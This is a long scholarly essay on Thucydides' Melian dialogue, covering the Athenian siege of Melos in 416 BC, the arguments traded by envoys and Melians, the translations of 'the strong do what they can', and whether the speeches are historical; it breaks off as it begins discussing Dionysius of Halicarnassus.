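# The Melian dialogue and the claim that the strong do what they can

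## What happened at Melos in 416 BC?

The Melian dialogue is a passage in the *History of the Peloponnesian War* by the Athenian historian Thucydides. It sets out, speech by speech, a negotiation in the summer of 416 BC between the leaders of Melos, a small island in the southern Aegean, and envoys from an Athenian army that had just landed there. The envoys told the Melians that Athens would destroy Melos unless it submitted and paid tribute. They declined to discuss whether this was just. They said that justice matters only between equally powerful sides, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

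That wording comes from Richard Crawley's Victorian translation, which is the most often quoted in English. The Greek is a little drier. Its last verb, *xynchorousin*, means to give way or concede, and where Crawley writes "equals in power" the Greek has *isē anankē*, "equal compulsion", meaning that each side can constrain the other. The sentence is in book 5, chapter 89 (5.89), and the dialogue runs from chapter 85 to chapter 113. Its claim, the Athenian thesis, has been quoted, taught and attacked ever since, usually with little of the surrounding story.

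The Melians refused to submit to Athens, so the Athenians besieged their city, which surrendered the following winter. The Athenians killed the men and sold the women and children as slaves.

### The war, the league and the truce

Athens and Sparta fought the Peloponnesian War from 431 to 404 BC. Sparta led an alliance of cities mainly in the Peloponnese, the southern part of mainland Greece, and was strongest on land. Athens had the best navy in Greece and an empire that paid for it.

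That empire had begun as an alliance. In 478 BC, after the Greeks had driven back a Persian invasion, Athens and many cities of the Aegean islands and coasts agreed to keep fighting Persia together. They kept their common treasury on the island of Delos, so modern historians call the alliance the Delian League. Each member gave either ships or an annual payment in silver, the tribute. Most came to prefer paying, and the Athenians used the silver to build and man their own ships, so the members grew weaker at sea as Athens grew stronger. When a city tried to leave, Athens forced it back in. By 416 the tribute went to Athens, and the Athenians decided how much each city owed and carved the amounts on marble for public display.

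Islands also had practical value to this system as places to land. A trireme, the standard warship, carried about 200 men and had almost no room for food, water or sleep, so its crew had to go ashore nearly every day. To control the Aegean, a navy needed the harbours along its routes.

When Athens sent its expedition to Melos in 416, it was formally at peace with Sparta. The two had sworn a fifty-year treaty in 421, known as the Peace of Nicias, but they kept it poorly. In 418 Athens sent 1,000 heavy infantry and 300 cavalry to help Argos, Sparta's old rival in the Peloponnese, and they lost to the Spartans at Mantinea. In the winter before the Melian expedition, a Spartan army marched into Argive territory, took a small place named Hysiae and killed every free man it captured there. In the summer of 416, the Athenian garrison at Pylos, a fort on the Peloponnesian coast, carried off so much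 Spartan property that Sparta gave its own side general permission to plunder Athenians in return, though Thucydides notes that it still did not renounce the treaty.

So Athens had ships and soldiers to spare, and Sparta, the one power that might have rescued Melos, was still at peace with Athens.

Thucydides did not regard this as peace. At 5.26 he counts the whole conflict as one war of 27 years and says that he lived through all of it. As a general in 424 he arrived too late to save Amphipolis, a valuable Athenian colony in the north, from a Spartan force, and Athens exiled him for twenty years. He was therefore not in Athens when the expedition sailed, and he was not on Melos. Scholars dispute how much of the conversation he could have known. He is still the main source for the military events, which he describes briefly and with little comment. He never finished the *History*, which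 breaks off in the events of 411.

### Melos and Athens before the expedition

Melos lies roughly 110 kilometres off the Greek mainland, in the Cyclades islands. Its people were Dorians, the branch of the Greeks that included the Spartans, and they regarded their city as a Spartan colony. Sparta did not govern Melos; a Greek colony was normally an independent city that kept religious and sentimental ties with its founders. A small circle of leading men ran the city, which the Melians believed was seven hundred years old.

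At the outbreak of the war, Melos and Thera, both founded by Spartans, were the only islands in the Cyclades outside the Athenian alliance. Athens first tried to change this in 426 BC. Charles Forster Smith's translation of Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1919) gives the force as sixty ships and 2,000 hoplites, heavy infantry who fought with shield and spear, under Nicias, who later negotiated peace with Sparta. According to Thucydides, the Athenians wanted to bring the Melians over because they were islanders who refused to be subject to Athens or even join its alliance. Nicias' men laid waste to the farmland, but the Melians still did not submit, and the fleet left to campaign elsewhere.

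In his account of 416, Thucydides writes that the Melians had at first stayed neutral but went to open war after the Athenians used force and ravaged their land. He does not describe anything the Melians did in this war. Some historians doubt that the Melians had been neutral, because an inscription records their gifts of silver to Sparta.

In 425/4, a year or so after the raid, the Athenians drew up a new and much higher list of tribute and put Melos on it for 15 talents. This was about 390 kilograms of silver, enough to pay the crew of a trireme for fifteen months. Naxos and Andros, both far larger islands, were also listed at 15 talents each, and Thera at 5. Judging by what other islands were paying, the sum for Melos was about double what its size would suggest. The Athenians may have thought the island rich, or they may have meant the figure as a penalty. Melos did not pay, and Athens,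 busy with Sparta, did nothing about it for most of a decade.

Before the ultimatum of 416, Athens had already attacked Melos once and demanded tribute from it once. Melos had almost no navy, yet it had successfully resisted both times. Thucydides reports no new offence that prompted the 416 expedition.

### The force that landed

In the summer of 416 the Athenian politician Alcibiades took twenty ships to Argos, arrested 300 men whom he suspected of favouring Sparta, and held them on islands under Athenian control. Thucydides mentions the expedition to Melos in the same sentence. It had 38 ships: thirty from Athens, six from Chios and two from Lesbos. By then, Chios and one city on Lesbos were the only league members still supplying ships instead of silver.

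Athens sent 1,200 of its own hoplites to Melos. Thucydides' Greek at 5.84 reads *diakosiois kai chiliois*, "two hundred and a thousand". The German editor Boehme, whose school edition of 1885 prints this text, comments on how the manuscripts spell the word for "Lesbian" in the same sentence but mentions no other reading of the number. Benjamin Jowett's translation and Rex Warner's, printed as *The Melian Dialogue*, also give 1,200. Crawley's translation wrongly gives 1,600, and many modern accounts repeat that figure.

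The source of the extra 400 men is unclear. Henry Dale's translation of Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War*, published in 1851–52, before Crawley's, already has 1,600. It also has 5,500 allied infantry where the Greek has about 1,500, so its numbers may be unreliable.

| Part of the force | Number in the Greek text |
|---|---|
| Ships | 38 |
| Athenian hoplites | 1,200 |
| Hoplites from the allies and islanders | about 1,500 |
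| Archers | 300 |
| Mounted archers | 20 |
| Soldiers in all | about 3,020 |

Thucydides does not count the rowers. If all the ships were triremes with full crews, they carried about 7,600 men, not including any soldiers aboard as passengers. He gives no figure for the Melians either, though both sides in the dialogue assume they are hopelessly outnumbered. More than half of the heavy infantry came from the allies, and some of these men were islanders whose own cities had accepted the terms Athens was about to offer Melos.

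The fleet was smaller than in Nicias' raid, but the army was larger. Nicias had ravaged the fields and left. This time the generals, Cleomedes and Tisias, camped on Melian land and sent envoys before damaging it.

### The terms and the answer

The Melian leaders did not let the Athenian envoys address the people, and had them speak instead to the magistrates and "the few", Thucydides' term for the governing circle. The envoys said they supposed the leaders were afraid that a crowd would find the Athenian case persuasive. Most Melians had no chance to question the envoys, though their lives depended on the answer their leaders gave.

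Athens offered its terms near the end of the talks (Thucydides 5.111). Melos would become an ally of Athens and pay tribute, and the Melians would keep their land. The envoys called this moderate, and it was ordinary for the empire, where dozens of cities had similar arrangements. The reported terms don't specify the amount of tribute or include a garrison, hostages or a change of government. But they would have ended the city's independence, since a tribute-paying ally of Athens could not choose its own wars or leave the alliance. The Melians called this slavery, meaning political subjection, though they also risked literal enslavement if they fought and lost.

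Athens refused to let Melos stay neutral. The Melians proposed neutrality during the talks, and again in their formal reply after the envoys had withdrawn to let them deliberate. They offered to be friends to Athens and enemies to neither side, and asked the Athenians to make a treaty that suited both cities and leave. They said they would not give up in a moment the freedom of a city seven hundred years old, and that they trusted the gods and Sparta to keep them safe. The envoys answered that people who staked so much on Spartans, luck and hope would lose the most, and went back to the camp.

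### The siege

The generals immediately began building a wall around the town, dividing the work among the contingents from each city. Greek armies of this period usually shut in the people of a well-defended city and waited until they were hungry, rather than storming it. Once the wall was up, most of the force sailed home, leaving a garrison of Athenians and allies to keep guard by land and sea.

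Before the end of the summer, the Melians attacked by night and took the part of the Athenian wall opposite the market. They killed some of the guards and brought grain and as many other useful supplies as they could back into the city. Boehme takes the market to be the one in the besiegers' camp, where the soldiers bought their food, which would fit the Melians' seizure of grain. The Athenians improved their watch, but in the winter the Melians captured another stretch of the wall, where only a few men were on guard.

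Sparta sent no help. The Spartans set out against Argos that winter but turned back at their own frontier because the sacrifices for crossing it were unfavorable. Thucydides reports this immediately before the second Melian sortie and draws no moral from it.

Athens responded to the sorties by sending a second force under Philocrates. The besiegers now pressed hard, and someone inside the city betrayed it, though Thucydides does not say who or how. The Melians then surrendered unconditionally, leaving the Athenians to decide what to do with them. Thucydides' verb for their surrender, *xynechoresan*, is the one the envoys had used at 5.89 for what the weak do. It is a common word for coming to terms, so the echo may be accidental, but it is hard to miss in the Greek.

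The Athenians killed all the grown men they had captured and sold the women and children into slavery. They later sent 500 settlers of their own, who held the island until Sparta expelled them near the end of the war. The Greek word for the men killed is *hebontas*, those who have come of age, which Warner translates as men of military age. Thucydides does not say what happened to the old, how many people were killed, or whether the assembly in Athens or the generals on Melos made the decision.

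Thucydides gives the talks twenty-nine chapters, but covers the killing, the enslavement and the resettlement in two short sentences, without a word of approval or blame. Boehme observes that he presents no other negotiation of any length in the work directly, as an exchange between the parties. In the next sentence, Thucydides reports that in the same winter the Athenians wanted to sail to Sicily again with a larger force and conquer it if they could, though most of them had no idea how big the island was or how many people lived there. That expedition ended two years later in the worst defeat Athens had suffered.

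Thucydides does not comment on the dialogue, and readers have interpreted it in three main ways. Many students of international relations take it as a founding text of realism, the view that power and interest govern international politics because no authority stands above states. On this reading, the Athenian envoys are telling the truth about the world. Others read it as tragic irony, because the Athenians lecture the Melians on the folly of hope shortly before their own hopes lead them to invade Sicily. A third group sees it as a study of overreach, in which a powerful city's judgement suffers once it stops recognising any limit except its own strength.

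## What do the Athenians and the Melians say to each other?

In modern editions, each turn in the Melian dialogue has its own chapter. The Athenians speak in the odd-numbered chapters and the Melians in the even-numbered ones. Most turns are short replies to the one before, so a reader can follow the argument point by point and notice where a speaker leaves a point unanswered.

### The rules of the discussion (85–89)

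The Melian leaders are too cautious to let the Athenians address the people, so the Athenians suggest that they be more careful still, by having neither side make speeches and by interrupting whenever they hear something they dislike (85). The Melians don't object to a calm exchange of views, but they say that the army on their land is hardly consistent with one (86). They add that the Athenians have come as judges in their own case, and that the talks will bring the Melians war if they prove that they are right and so refuse to yield, or slavery if the Athenians persuade them.

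The envoys never answer this. They say they will end the talks unless the Melians have come to discuss how to save their city, based on the facts in front of them (87). The Melians reply that people in their position naturally turn to all sorts of arguments, but they accept that survival is the subject and let the discussion go ahead on Athenian terms (88).

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes translated the *History* in 1629 and defended the envoys' approach in an essay printed with it. He thought the generals most likely had orders to take the island by any means and no power to refer the justice of the case back to Athens. So they had no reason to debate whether to take it, only whether to do so "by fair or foul means". If he is right, the two sides are discussing different questions, because the Melians keep asking Athens to leave them alone and the envoys may have had no authority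 to agree.

At 89 the Athenians propose a trade. They won't claim that they deserve their empire for defeating the Persians, or that Melos has wronged them. In return, the Melians should not expect to persuade them by saying that Melos stayed out of Sparta's campaigns although it is a Spartan colony, or that it has done Athens no harm. (The Greek could also mean that Melos stayed out of the Athenian alliance *because* it is a Spartan colony, and Hobbes takes it that way.) The trade favours Athens, which gives up arguments that its envoys say nobody would believe. The Athenians then say that both sides should aim at what is possible, and give their reason in the dialogue's most famous sentence.

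### The Greek of 5.89

| Greek | Literal meaning | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| *dikaia men* | just things, on the one hand | A plural adjective; most English versions have "justice" or "right" |
| *en to anthropeio logo* | in human reckoning | *Logos* can mean speech, argument or reasoning |
| *apo tēs isēs anankēs* | from equal compulsion | The condition for the judgement |
| *krinetai* | are judged | Also the verb for deciding a legal case |
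| *dynata de* | possible things, on the other | Answers *dikaia men* |
| *hoi prouchontes* | those who are ahead | That is, in strength |
| *prassousi* | do, or exact | Greeks also used it of collecting money owed |
| *kai hoi astheneis* | and the weak | |
| *xynchorousin* | give way, concede | Has no clear object |

The sentence contrasts what is just with what is possible. Sententiae Antiquae's *The Strong and the Weak* (2025), an essay on a classics website, expresses doubt that English can convey the contrast. The Athenian envoys have just told the Melians to aim at "the possible", and now they explain who decides what is possible. Graves's 1891 commentary, *The Fifth Book of Thucydides*, paraphrases their explanation as "that is possible which the strong effect and the weak acquiesce in".

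Graves thinks "compulsion" here probably means the power to compel, though it could mean being under compulsion. The choice makes little difference when the compulsion is equal, since each side then constrains the other. His reading of "human reckoning" as the reasoning of practical men, as opposed to philosophers and fanatics, matters more. Rex Warner's translation also has "practical people", but the Greek adjective means only "human". Adding "practical" makes anyone who disagrees with the envoys sound impractical before the argument begins.

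Six English translations of Thucydides differ in how they word the three parts of the sentence. The most recent is by the classicist Johanna Hanink, in *How to Think about War*.

| Translator | When justice counts | The strong | The weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes, 1629 | "when the necessity is equal" | "exact as much as they can" | "yield to such conditions as they can get" |
| Crawley, 1874 | "between equals in power" | "do what they can" | "suffer what they must" |
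| Jowett, 1881 | "where the pressure of necessity is equal" | "exact what they can" | "grant what they must" |
| Smith, 1919–23 | "when the necessity on both sides is equal" | "exact what they can" | "yield what they must" |
| Warner, 1954 | "equality of power to compel" | "do what they have the power to do" | "accept what they have to accept" |
| Hanink, 2019 | "when the parties are on equal footing" | "do what their power permits" | "have no choice but to accept it" |

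Crawley's version is so familiar that Wiktionary's *the strong do what they can* lists it as an English proverb. His "suffer" makes the weak passive, whereas the Greek verb, *xynchorousin*, describes something they do. Perseus' *συγχωρέω*, an online copy of the standard dictionary entry for the verb, lists making way, yielding, coming to terms, acquiescing, conceding a point in argument and even forgiving a debt, but not suffering. One passage it cites is 1.140, where Pericles, the leading Athenian statesman at the start of the war, warns his fellow citizens that if they give way to Sparta on one demand they will at once face a larger one. Giving way is clearly a choice there, and the Athenians chose not to. In older English, "suffer" could also mean "allow", which is much closer to the Greek, but few people who quote Crawley now will hear it that way.

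The "must" in Crawley's translation has no equivalent in the Greek clause. The classicist Mary Beard complained in The New York Review of Books in 2010 that Thucydides wrote only that "the weak comply". She adds that the verb for what the strong do could mean "do", "exact" or even "extort", and that these give very different pictures of power. Jowett and Charles Forster Smith, in his Thucydides, also use "must", while Warner and Hanink express the necessity in other ways. Of the six translators, only Hobbes leaves it out, and his weak still seem to be bargaining. People quoting the line have since strengthened the necessity. Carney at Davos' *On the Saying of Thucydides* gives the text of a speech by Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, in which the weak "must suffer what they must".

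The translators had some basis for adding the necessity. The first half of the sentence is about compulsion, so a reader can reasonably infer that the weak concede because somebody compels them. But the envoys don't say so. They describe what weak parties do, and a weak party can reply that it would rather not concede, which is more or less what the Melians go on to say.

### Interest and security (90–99)

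The Melians accept the Athenians' ban on arguments from justice, and argue instead that fairness is in Athens' interest (90). They say it is useful to preserve a principle that is good for everyone, which is that people in danger can appeal to what is fair and gain something by it even when their case falls short of strict proof. A city that is strong now may need this protection later, and Athens may need it more than most, because its fall would bring the heaviest vengeance and make it an example to the world.

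Graves takes this warning to mean that Athens would be punished severely enough to deter others from lawless ambition. In Hobbes's translation of Thucydides, Athens itself sets the example, and its enemies would one day copy what it had done at Melos. Hobbes's version makes the argument stronger, because sparing Melos would then make Athens a little safer.

The envoys reply that they are not dismayed by the prospect of losing their empire (91). They say that a power that rules others, as Sparta does, is not cruel to those it defeats. The real danger, they say, is that subjects will rise up by themselves and overpower their rulers, and Athens will take that risk. This doesn't really answer the Melians' point, because if Athens has to fear angry subjects, it has more use for a custom of mercy towards the defeated.

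The Athenian envoys then say that they have come for the good of the empire, and that they want to rule Melos without trouble and see it survive, for the benefit of both sides. The Melians ask how it could be as useful for them to be slaves as for Athens to be master (92). The envoys answer that the Melians would avoid the worst by submitting, and Athens would profit by not destroying them (93). The Athenians count this as a gain for Melos because they compare submission with the destruction they themselves are threatening, while the Melians compare it with the independence they had before the fleet arrived.

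The Melians now ask whether Athens would accept them as neutrals, friendly but allied to neither side (94). The envoys refuse, arguing that Melian hostility does Athens less harm than Melian friendship would (95). Athens' subjects would see the friendship as a sign of weakness and the hatred as proof of power. Graves compares this argument to a speech by Cleon, the politician who in 427 BC urged the Athenians to kill the men of Mytilene, a city on Lesbos that had revolted. Cleon said that people despise those who court them and admire those who don't give way.

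The Melians ask whether the subjects see no difference between cities that have nothing to do with Athens and cities that are mostly Athenian colonies or defeated rebels (96). The envoys answer that the subjects think both have equally good claims in terms of right (97). The subjects believe that independent cities stay independent because they are strong, and that Athens leaves them alone out of fear. The envoys conclude that conquering Melos would make the empire safer as well as larger, especially since the Melians are weak islanders and Athens rules the sea.

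This is the core of the Athenian case, and it rests on what other people would conclude from Melos's independence, not on Melos being dangerous. The envoys also make the awkward admission that their subjects think the cities Athens has conquered have as much right on their side as those it has not.

The Melians answer that onlookers may also draw conclusions that hurt Athens. They argue that every city that is still neutral will look at Melos, expect Athens to attack it too, and become an enemy (98). Athens would be strengthening the enemies it already has and creating others who had never thought of fighting it.

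The envoys answer that mainland cities don't worry them much, because those cities feel secure in their freedom and will be slow to take precautions (99). They don't deny that these neutrals will be alarmed. They worry more about islanders outside the empire, like the Melians, and subjects already bitter at its constraint, since these are the most likely to act recklessly. The envoys thus concede that Athens' own rule produces some of the danger that conquest is supposed to protect it from. The Greek for "constraint" here, *anankaion*, comes from the same root as the "compulsion" of 5.89.

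### Honour and hope (100–103)

The Melians conclude from all this that if Athens will risk so much to keep its empire, and its subjects will risk so much to escape it, then people who are still free would be base and cowardly not to try everything before submitting (100).

The Athenian envoys reply that the Melians should think about staying alive and not resisting people who are far stronger, rather than about honour (5.101). Honour and shame, they say, are at stake only in a contest between equals. At 5.89 they made equality a condition for talking about justice, and here they extend it to shame. The extension is not obvious, since many people think it a disgrace to give in to a stronger opponent without trying, though no disgrace to lose to one. The envoys offer no argument against this view.

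The Melians then argue that fortune in war is sometimes more even than the difference in numbers would lead one to expect. Submission would end all hope at once, they say, while action leaves some hope that they may "stand upright" (102).

The Athenians reply with a short lecture on hope, and Jowett's version keeps the Greek image of hope as a woman (103). They say she comforts people in danger, and those with plenty in reserve may lose by trusting her but will not lose everything. She is extravagant by nature, though, and people who stake all they have on one throw see what she is only when they are ruined and it is too late to take care. The Athenians urge the Melians, who are weak and depend on a single turn of the scale, not to behave like the many who could still save themselves by human means but turn to prophecies and oracles once their visible hopes have gone.

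The envoys argue that hope can be reasonable for people with enough reserves to survive a loss, but that the same gamble can ruin people without them. The Melians, however, have already said that they regard submission as a kind of ruin too. How good their chances were and whether the gamble was rational are separate questions.

### The gods and the Spartans (104–110)

The Melians reply that they know how hard it will be to fight against Athens' power and fortune (104). But they trust that the gods will give them fortune as good as the Athenians', because they are righteous men facing unjust ones, and that Sparta will make up for what they lack in strength. They say the Spartans are bound to come, if only out of kinship and a sense of shame.

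The envoys expect at least as much favour from the gods as the Melians do, since nothing they claim or do goes beyond what people believe about the gods or want for themselves (105). They say it is a law that gods and men, by a necessity of their nature, rule wherever they have the power. The Athenians did not make this law and were not the first to act on it. They found it in force and will leave it to exist for ever, and the Melians or anyone else with the same power would act as they do.

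The Athenians are careful about how much they claim to know, saying in Jowett's version, "Of the gods we believe, and of men we know". Graves also points out that the passage echoes a speech that Athenians gave at Sparta in 432 BC, before the war began (1.76), so Thucydides does not present the idea as one the envoys made up for the occasion.

The law stated at 5.105 goes further than the thesis of 5.89, which was about when people take justice into account and left open what the strong choose to do with their freedom. Under the law, the strong seem to have no choice, because they are now under a necessity themselves, one that comes from their own nature. The envoys still expect the Melians to deliberate and choose sensibly.

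The Athenians are scornful about Sparta. They congratulate the Melians on their innocence and say they do not envy their folly. They say the Spartans behave extremely well among themselves and under their own laws, but in their dealings with everyone else are the clearest case the envoys know of people who consider what they like honourable and what suits them just.

The Melians agree that Sparta follows its interest, and argue that it will therefore not betray its own colonists, since that would lose it the trust of its friends in Greece and help its enemies (106). This is probably their neatest reply, and the Athenian envoys have to define interest more narrowly to meet it. They answer that interest goes with safety, while justice and honour involve danger, which the Spartans are generally the least willing to risk (107).

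The rest of the exchange is about military practicalities. The Melians think Sparta would take risks for them that it would not take for others, because their island is close to the Peloponnese and their kinship with the Spartans makes them reliable (108). The Athenians answer that an ally looks for clear superiority in power in those who ask for help, not goodwill. They say the Spartans trust their own resources so little that they attack even their neighbours only with a crowd of allies, and are hardly likely to cross to an island while Athens controls the sea (109).

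The Melians reply that Sparta could send its allies instead. The Cretan Sea is wide, they say, and it is harder for those who control it to catch a ship than for the ship to slip through. If that failed, the Spartans could invade Athenian territory or go after the allies "whom Brasidas did not reach" (110). Brasidas, a Spartan general, had taken Amphipolis and won over several other northern cities from Athens in the 420s, so the threat had a recent precedent. The Melians are now arguing from what Sparta could do rather than what it ought to do, and they give no evidence that it intended to do any of it.

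### The advice at 5.111

The last long Athenian speech begins by answering the threat of a diversion. The envoys say one might happen, but Athens has never abandoned a siege for fear of anyone else. Graves cites two earlier cases in the *History*, at Aegina and Mytilene, where the Athenians kept up a siege although their enemies attacked elsewhere. The envoys then complain that the Melians promised to discuss how to save their city but have said nothing anyone could rely on. They say the Melians' strongest arguments are hopes about the future, and their actual resources are tiny.

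The Athenian envoys then warn the Melians about the word "disgrace". Many people, they say, have seen clearly what they were heading for and still been drawn into disaster by the mere sound of this word. These people end up with a worse disgrace than bad luck could have given them, because they brought it on themselves by folly. The envoys had said at 101 that shame was irrelevant, but here they use it themselves.

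The Athenians see no disgrace in yielding to the greatest city in Greece when it offers moderate terms, and they support this with a general rule. In the Perseus text, the rule is that those who do not yield to equals (*isois*), who behave well towards the stronger (*kreissosi*) and who are moderate (*metrioi*) towards the weaker (*hessous*) will generally do best. Crawley's "on the whole succeed best" is about right. Warner's translation calls the maxim "the safe rule" and Jowett's calls it "the path of safety", but the Greek verb, *orthointo*, means to prosper, or more literally to stand upright. It echoes the Melians' wish at 102 to "stand upright" by fighting, and the envoys are in effect offering them another way to do so.

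People quote this rule far less often than 5.89, although the same envoys state both on the same subject. The rule covers how to deal with equals, stronger powers and weaker ones, and it requires restraint from the strong. Only the part about stronger powers applies to Melos, which has no equal to defy in these talks and nobody weaker to treat well. The advice about moderation can therefore only be for a city in Athens' position.

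The envoys clearly think Athens is already following this maxim. They have just used the same word, *metria*, to describe their terms. To them, moderation means asking for less than they could take, and asking before attacking, but it does not require leaving a weaker city independent. On this reading, the maxim is compatible with the law of nature at 5.105, that the strong will rule where they can, because that law does not specify how harshly they will do it.

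The Athenians' maxim at 5.111, which recommends moderation toward the weak, does not fit easily with 5.89 as people usually quote it. If the strong simply do what they can, there is little point in recommending moderation to them. The maxim implies that they can choose how much of their power to use, and that using all of it is often a mistake. The envoys justify it by success, so they can hold on to it without letting justice back into the discussion. The Melians had already appealed to Athens' interest at 5.90 and 5.98, when they said that harshness would do Athens more harm than good. By 5.111 the two sides seem to agree that a strong city has an interest in restraint, but to disagree about whether that includes accepting Melos' neutrality.

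The envoys do not say how long the duty of moderation lasts. Their maxim does not limit it to weaker parties who submit in time, though one could read it that way and argue that the Melians lost any claim to moderation by refusing. The Melians were never weaker than after their surrender, so by the envoys' own standard, the killing of the men is hard to describe as moderate.

The Athenian envoys end their speech by warning the Melians that they have only one country and that this one decision will save it or ruin it. The Melians refuse, for the reasons they have already given (112). The envoys reply that the Melians are the only people who regard the future as more certain than what is in front of their eyes (113). This complaint goes back to the rule the envoys laid down at 87.

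### Fact, prediction and value

Only some of what the envoys present as realism is a claim of fact. They make factual claims when they say that the subjects of Athens take a neutral island as a sign of weakness (97) and that Athens has never given up a siege out of fear (111). Their law of nature is also a factual claim, at least where it concerns human beings (105). Historical evidence can count for or against each of these claims, and the more sweeping the claim, the easier it is to refute. "Wherever they have the power" allows no exceptions, so one clear case of a state that could have ruled another and chose not to would refute the law.

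Other Athenian claims are predictions that Sparta will not cross the sea to help Melos (109), that the mainland cities will be slow to take precautions (99), and that Sparta would not be cruel to a defeated Athens (91). Events can test these predictions, though not conclusively. Sparta did stay away that winter, but a prediction can come true by luck, and anyone judging the Melians' decision has to ask what they could have known in the summer.

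The envoys also make value judgments. They say that the Melians should put survival before everything else (87), that yielding to a much stronger power is no disgrace (101), and that the terms are reasonable (111). The events of the siege could not prove or disprove these judgments. Even if the Athenians were right about the military facts and about what Sparta would do, the Melians could still believe, without getting any fact wrong, that some things are worth fighting for with very little chance of success.

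The thesis at 5.89 is hard to classify because it can be read as a description of what people do or as a claim about what they ought to do. The Greek wording is descriptive: in human reckoning, people judge questions of justice where compulsion is equal. The envoys use the thesis to rule the Melians' case out of the discussion, but that requires a claim about what people ought to do, which a description of how they usually behave does not establish by itself.

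## Did the conversation take place as Thucydides gives it?

Few historians doubt that Athenian envoys met the leaders of Melos in the summer of 416, made a demand and came away with a refusal. It is much less certain that the two sides used the arguments Thucydides gives them. Near the start of the *History*, he describes a method of composing speeches that gave him considerable freedom over their content.

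### Thucydides' rule for speeches

Thucydides states his rule for speeches at 1.22. In Crawley's translation, available online as *On the writing of history*, he says that he heard some speeches himself and got others from various sources, and that all were hard to remember word for word. He therefore had the speakers say what he thought was "demanded of them by the various occasions", while keeping as close as possible to the general sense of what they really said.

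These two aims conflict whenever a real speaker spoke badly or forgot his best argument. The words "as close as possible" also mean that Thucydides' fidelity depended on how much he knew. He could follow the actual discussion if he had a good witness, but had little to follow if he knew only the outcome. He does not say how much he knew about any particular speech.

The Greek for "general sense" is *xympasa gnome*, and *gnome* can mean an opinion, a judgement or a proposal. Rawlings (2021), in *Thucydides' Εργα*, gives both "overall sense" and "general policy" as possible translations. If Thucydides meant policy, he needed to know only that the Athenians at Melos demanded submission and the Melians refused, but if he meant the overall sense, he should also have known the main lines of argument.

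Rawlings thinks Thucydides meant readers to trust the speeches less than the events. Thucydides says that neither he nor his informants could remember the exact words of the speeches. In the next sentence he says that he investigated what people did in the war as exactly as he could, questioning witnesses who often disagreed. Rawlings takes this to mean that he claims complete accuracy for the deeds and only approximation for the speeches. Thucydides would then be vouching more strongly for the siege and the killings than for the talks that came before them.

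Most scholars take "what was demanded" to mean that Thucydides wrote what the situation required, whether or not anyone had said it. Schütrumpf argues in *As I thought that the speakers most likely might have spoken* that Thucydides was instead estimating what people had probably said, much as orators of the time argued from probability. If he is right, Thucydides inferred that the envoys had spoken this bluntly and was presenting that as history. On the usual reading, their bluntness may only be part of the best case Thucydides could make for them.

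### Who could have told him?

Thucydides could have learned about the conversation from witnesses, although he was in exile, the leaders of Melos had kept the public out, and the Athenians later killed the Melian men they captured. In *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, first published in 1993, Bosworth (2009) estimates that dozens of Melians took part, enough for the details to become widely known. The Athenian envoys also reported to their generals, and Bosworth thinks that either the envoys or the generals may have passed the gist to Thucydides, directly or through someone else.

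Exile may even have helped, since Thucydides says at 5.26 that it let him observe both sides, especially the Peloponnesians, and any Melian who escaped would probably have looked to Sparta for shelter. *Sparta und seine Freunde im Dekeleischen Krieg* (Bleckmann 1993) points out that Thucydides reports the killing only of men the Athenians had captured. Others could have fled or been away when the siege began. One Melian, Theopompus, had a statue in the monument at Delphi for Sparta's decisive naval victory of 405. Nothing shows that Thucydides met him, or that any survivor had been at the talks, but informants on the Melian side are at least possible.

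Simon Hornblower, who wrote a three-volume commentary on the *History*, pointed out to Bosworth that Thucydides calls the envoys ambassadors of the Athenians. This might mean they had instructions from the Council of Five Hundred in Athens and some freedom to negotiate. If so, they would presumably have reported to the Council, and many more people would have heard their account. Bosworth replies that Thucydides plainly says the generals sent them.

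### A scene set out like a play

Thucydides usually gives a long speech, or two opposed ones. The *History* has a few short exchanges, such as the conversation at 3.113 in which a herald from Ambracia learns how many of his people have died, but Thucydides sustains dialogue through a whole debate only at Melos. He introduces the Athenians' opening remarks and the Melians' first reply in his own voice, and after that only labels identify the speakers. The Italian scholar Silvana Cagnazzi proposed moving some of these labels, giving chapters 86 and 87 to the Melians and 88 to 91 to the Athenians. The Athenians would then begin politely and the Melians would respond rudely, which Bosworth finds very hard to accept.

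The unusual dialogue form could be a sign of invention, but it could equally reflect what happened, since the Athenian envoys propose a point-by-point discussion. In 425, Spartan envoys had similarly asked Athens to let a small group discuss peace terms quietly (4.22). Bosworth concludes that Thucydides used dialogue because something like a dialogue took place, though he grants that the real one must have been less balanced and less artificial.

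The wording is harder to attribute to the speakers. At 4.108, Thucydides says in his own voice, about the cities that Brasidas won over from Athens, that people entrust what they want to careless hope and use their reason only to reject what they dislike. Bosworth notes that the envoys make the same complaint about the Melians in very similar language. Their law of nature also resembles a remark by the Syracusan politician Hermocrates at 4.61, that it is human nature to rule those who yield. Bosworth treats such ideas as common opinion in Greece, and real envoys could have held them. But since these speakers from rival cities sound like each other and like Thucydides, he most likely wrote their words himself.

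The Athenians also leave out complaints they could have made. The Melians had been at war with them, at least nominally, since the raid of 426, and had never paid the tribute listed for them in 425/4. Thucydides does not mention that list anywhere, so its absence here may have little to do with Melos. Bosworth thinks Thucydides considered the grievances unimportant compared with the military situation.

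Thucydides also reports no debate about Melos in the Athenian assembly. James (2024), in *Indicting the Athenians in the Melian dialogue*, contrasts this with the debates over Mytilene and Sicily, which Thucydides gives at length. If the assembly did debate the expedition, its supporters probably listed whatever Melos had done against Athens. Thucydides could change the picture a good deal just by leaving things out. A conference paper on an earlier part of the war, *Unreported Speeches in Thucydides 2.55-65*, argues that he played down political quarrels in Athens through his choice of speeches, without inventing anything.

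Real envoys might have left out their complaints because the Melian leaders would have rejected them. But an envoy who wants a surrender loses little by mentioning a grievance, so it is a bit suspicious that these envoys mention none. Thucydides had a clear literary reason to omit the complaints, since they would have distracted the reader from the argument about power.

### Dionysius and the modern historians

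The oldest surviving attack on the dialogue is by Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek teacher of rhetoric who worked in Rome in the late first century BC. He devoted chapters 37 to 41 of his essay *On Thucydides* to the dialogue. *Dionysius of Halicarnassus on Thucydides* (de Jonge 2015) explains that ancient readers generally admired Thucydides as a champion of truth. Dionysius was therefore attacking him where his reputation was strongest.

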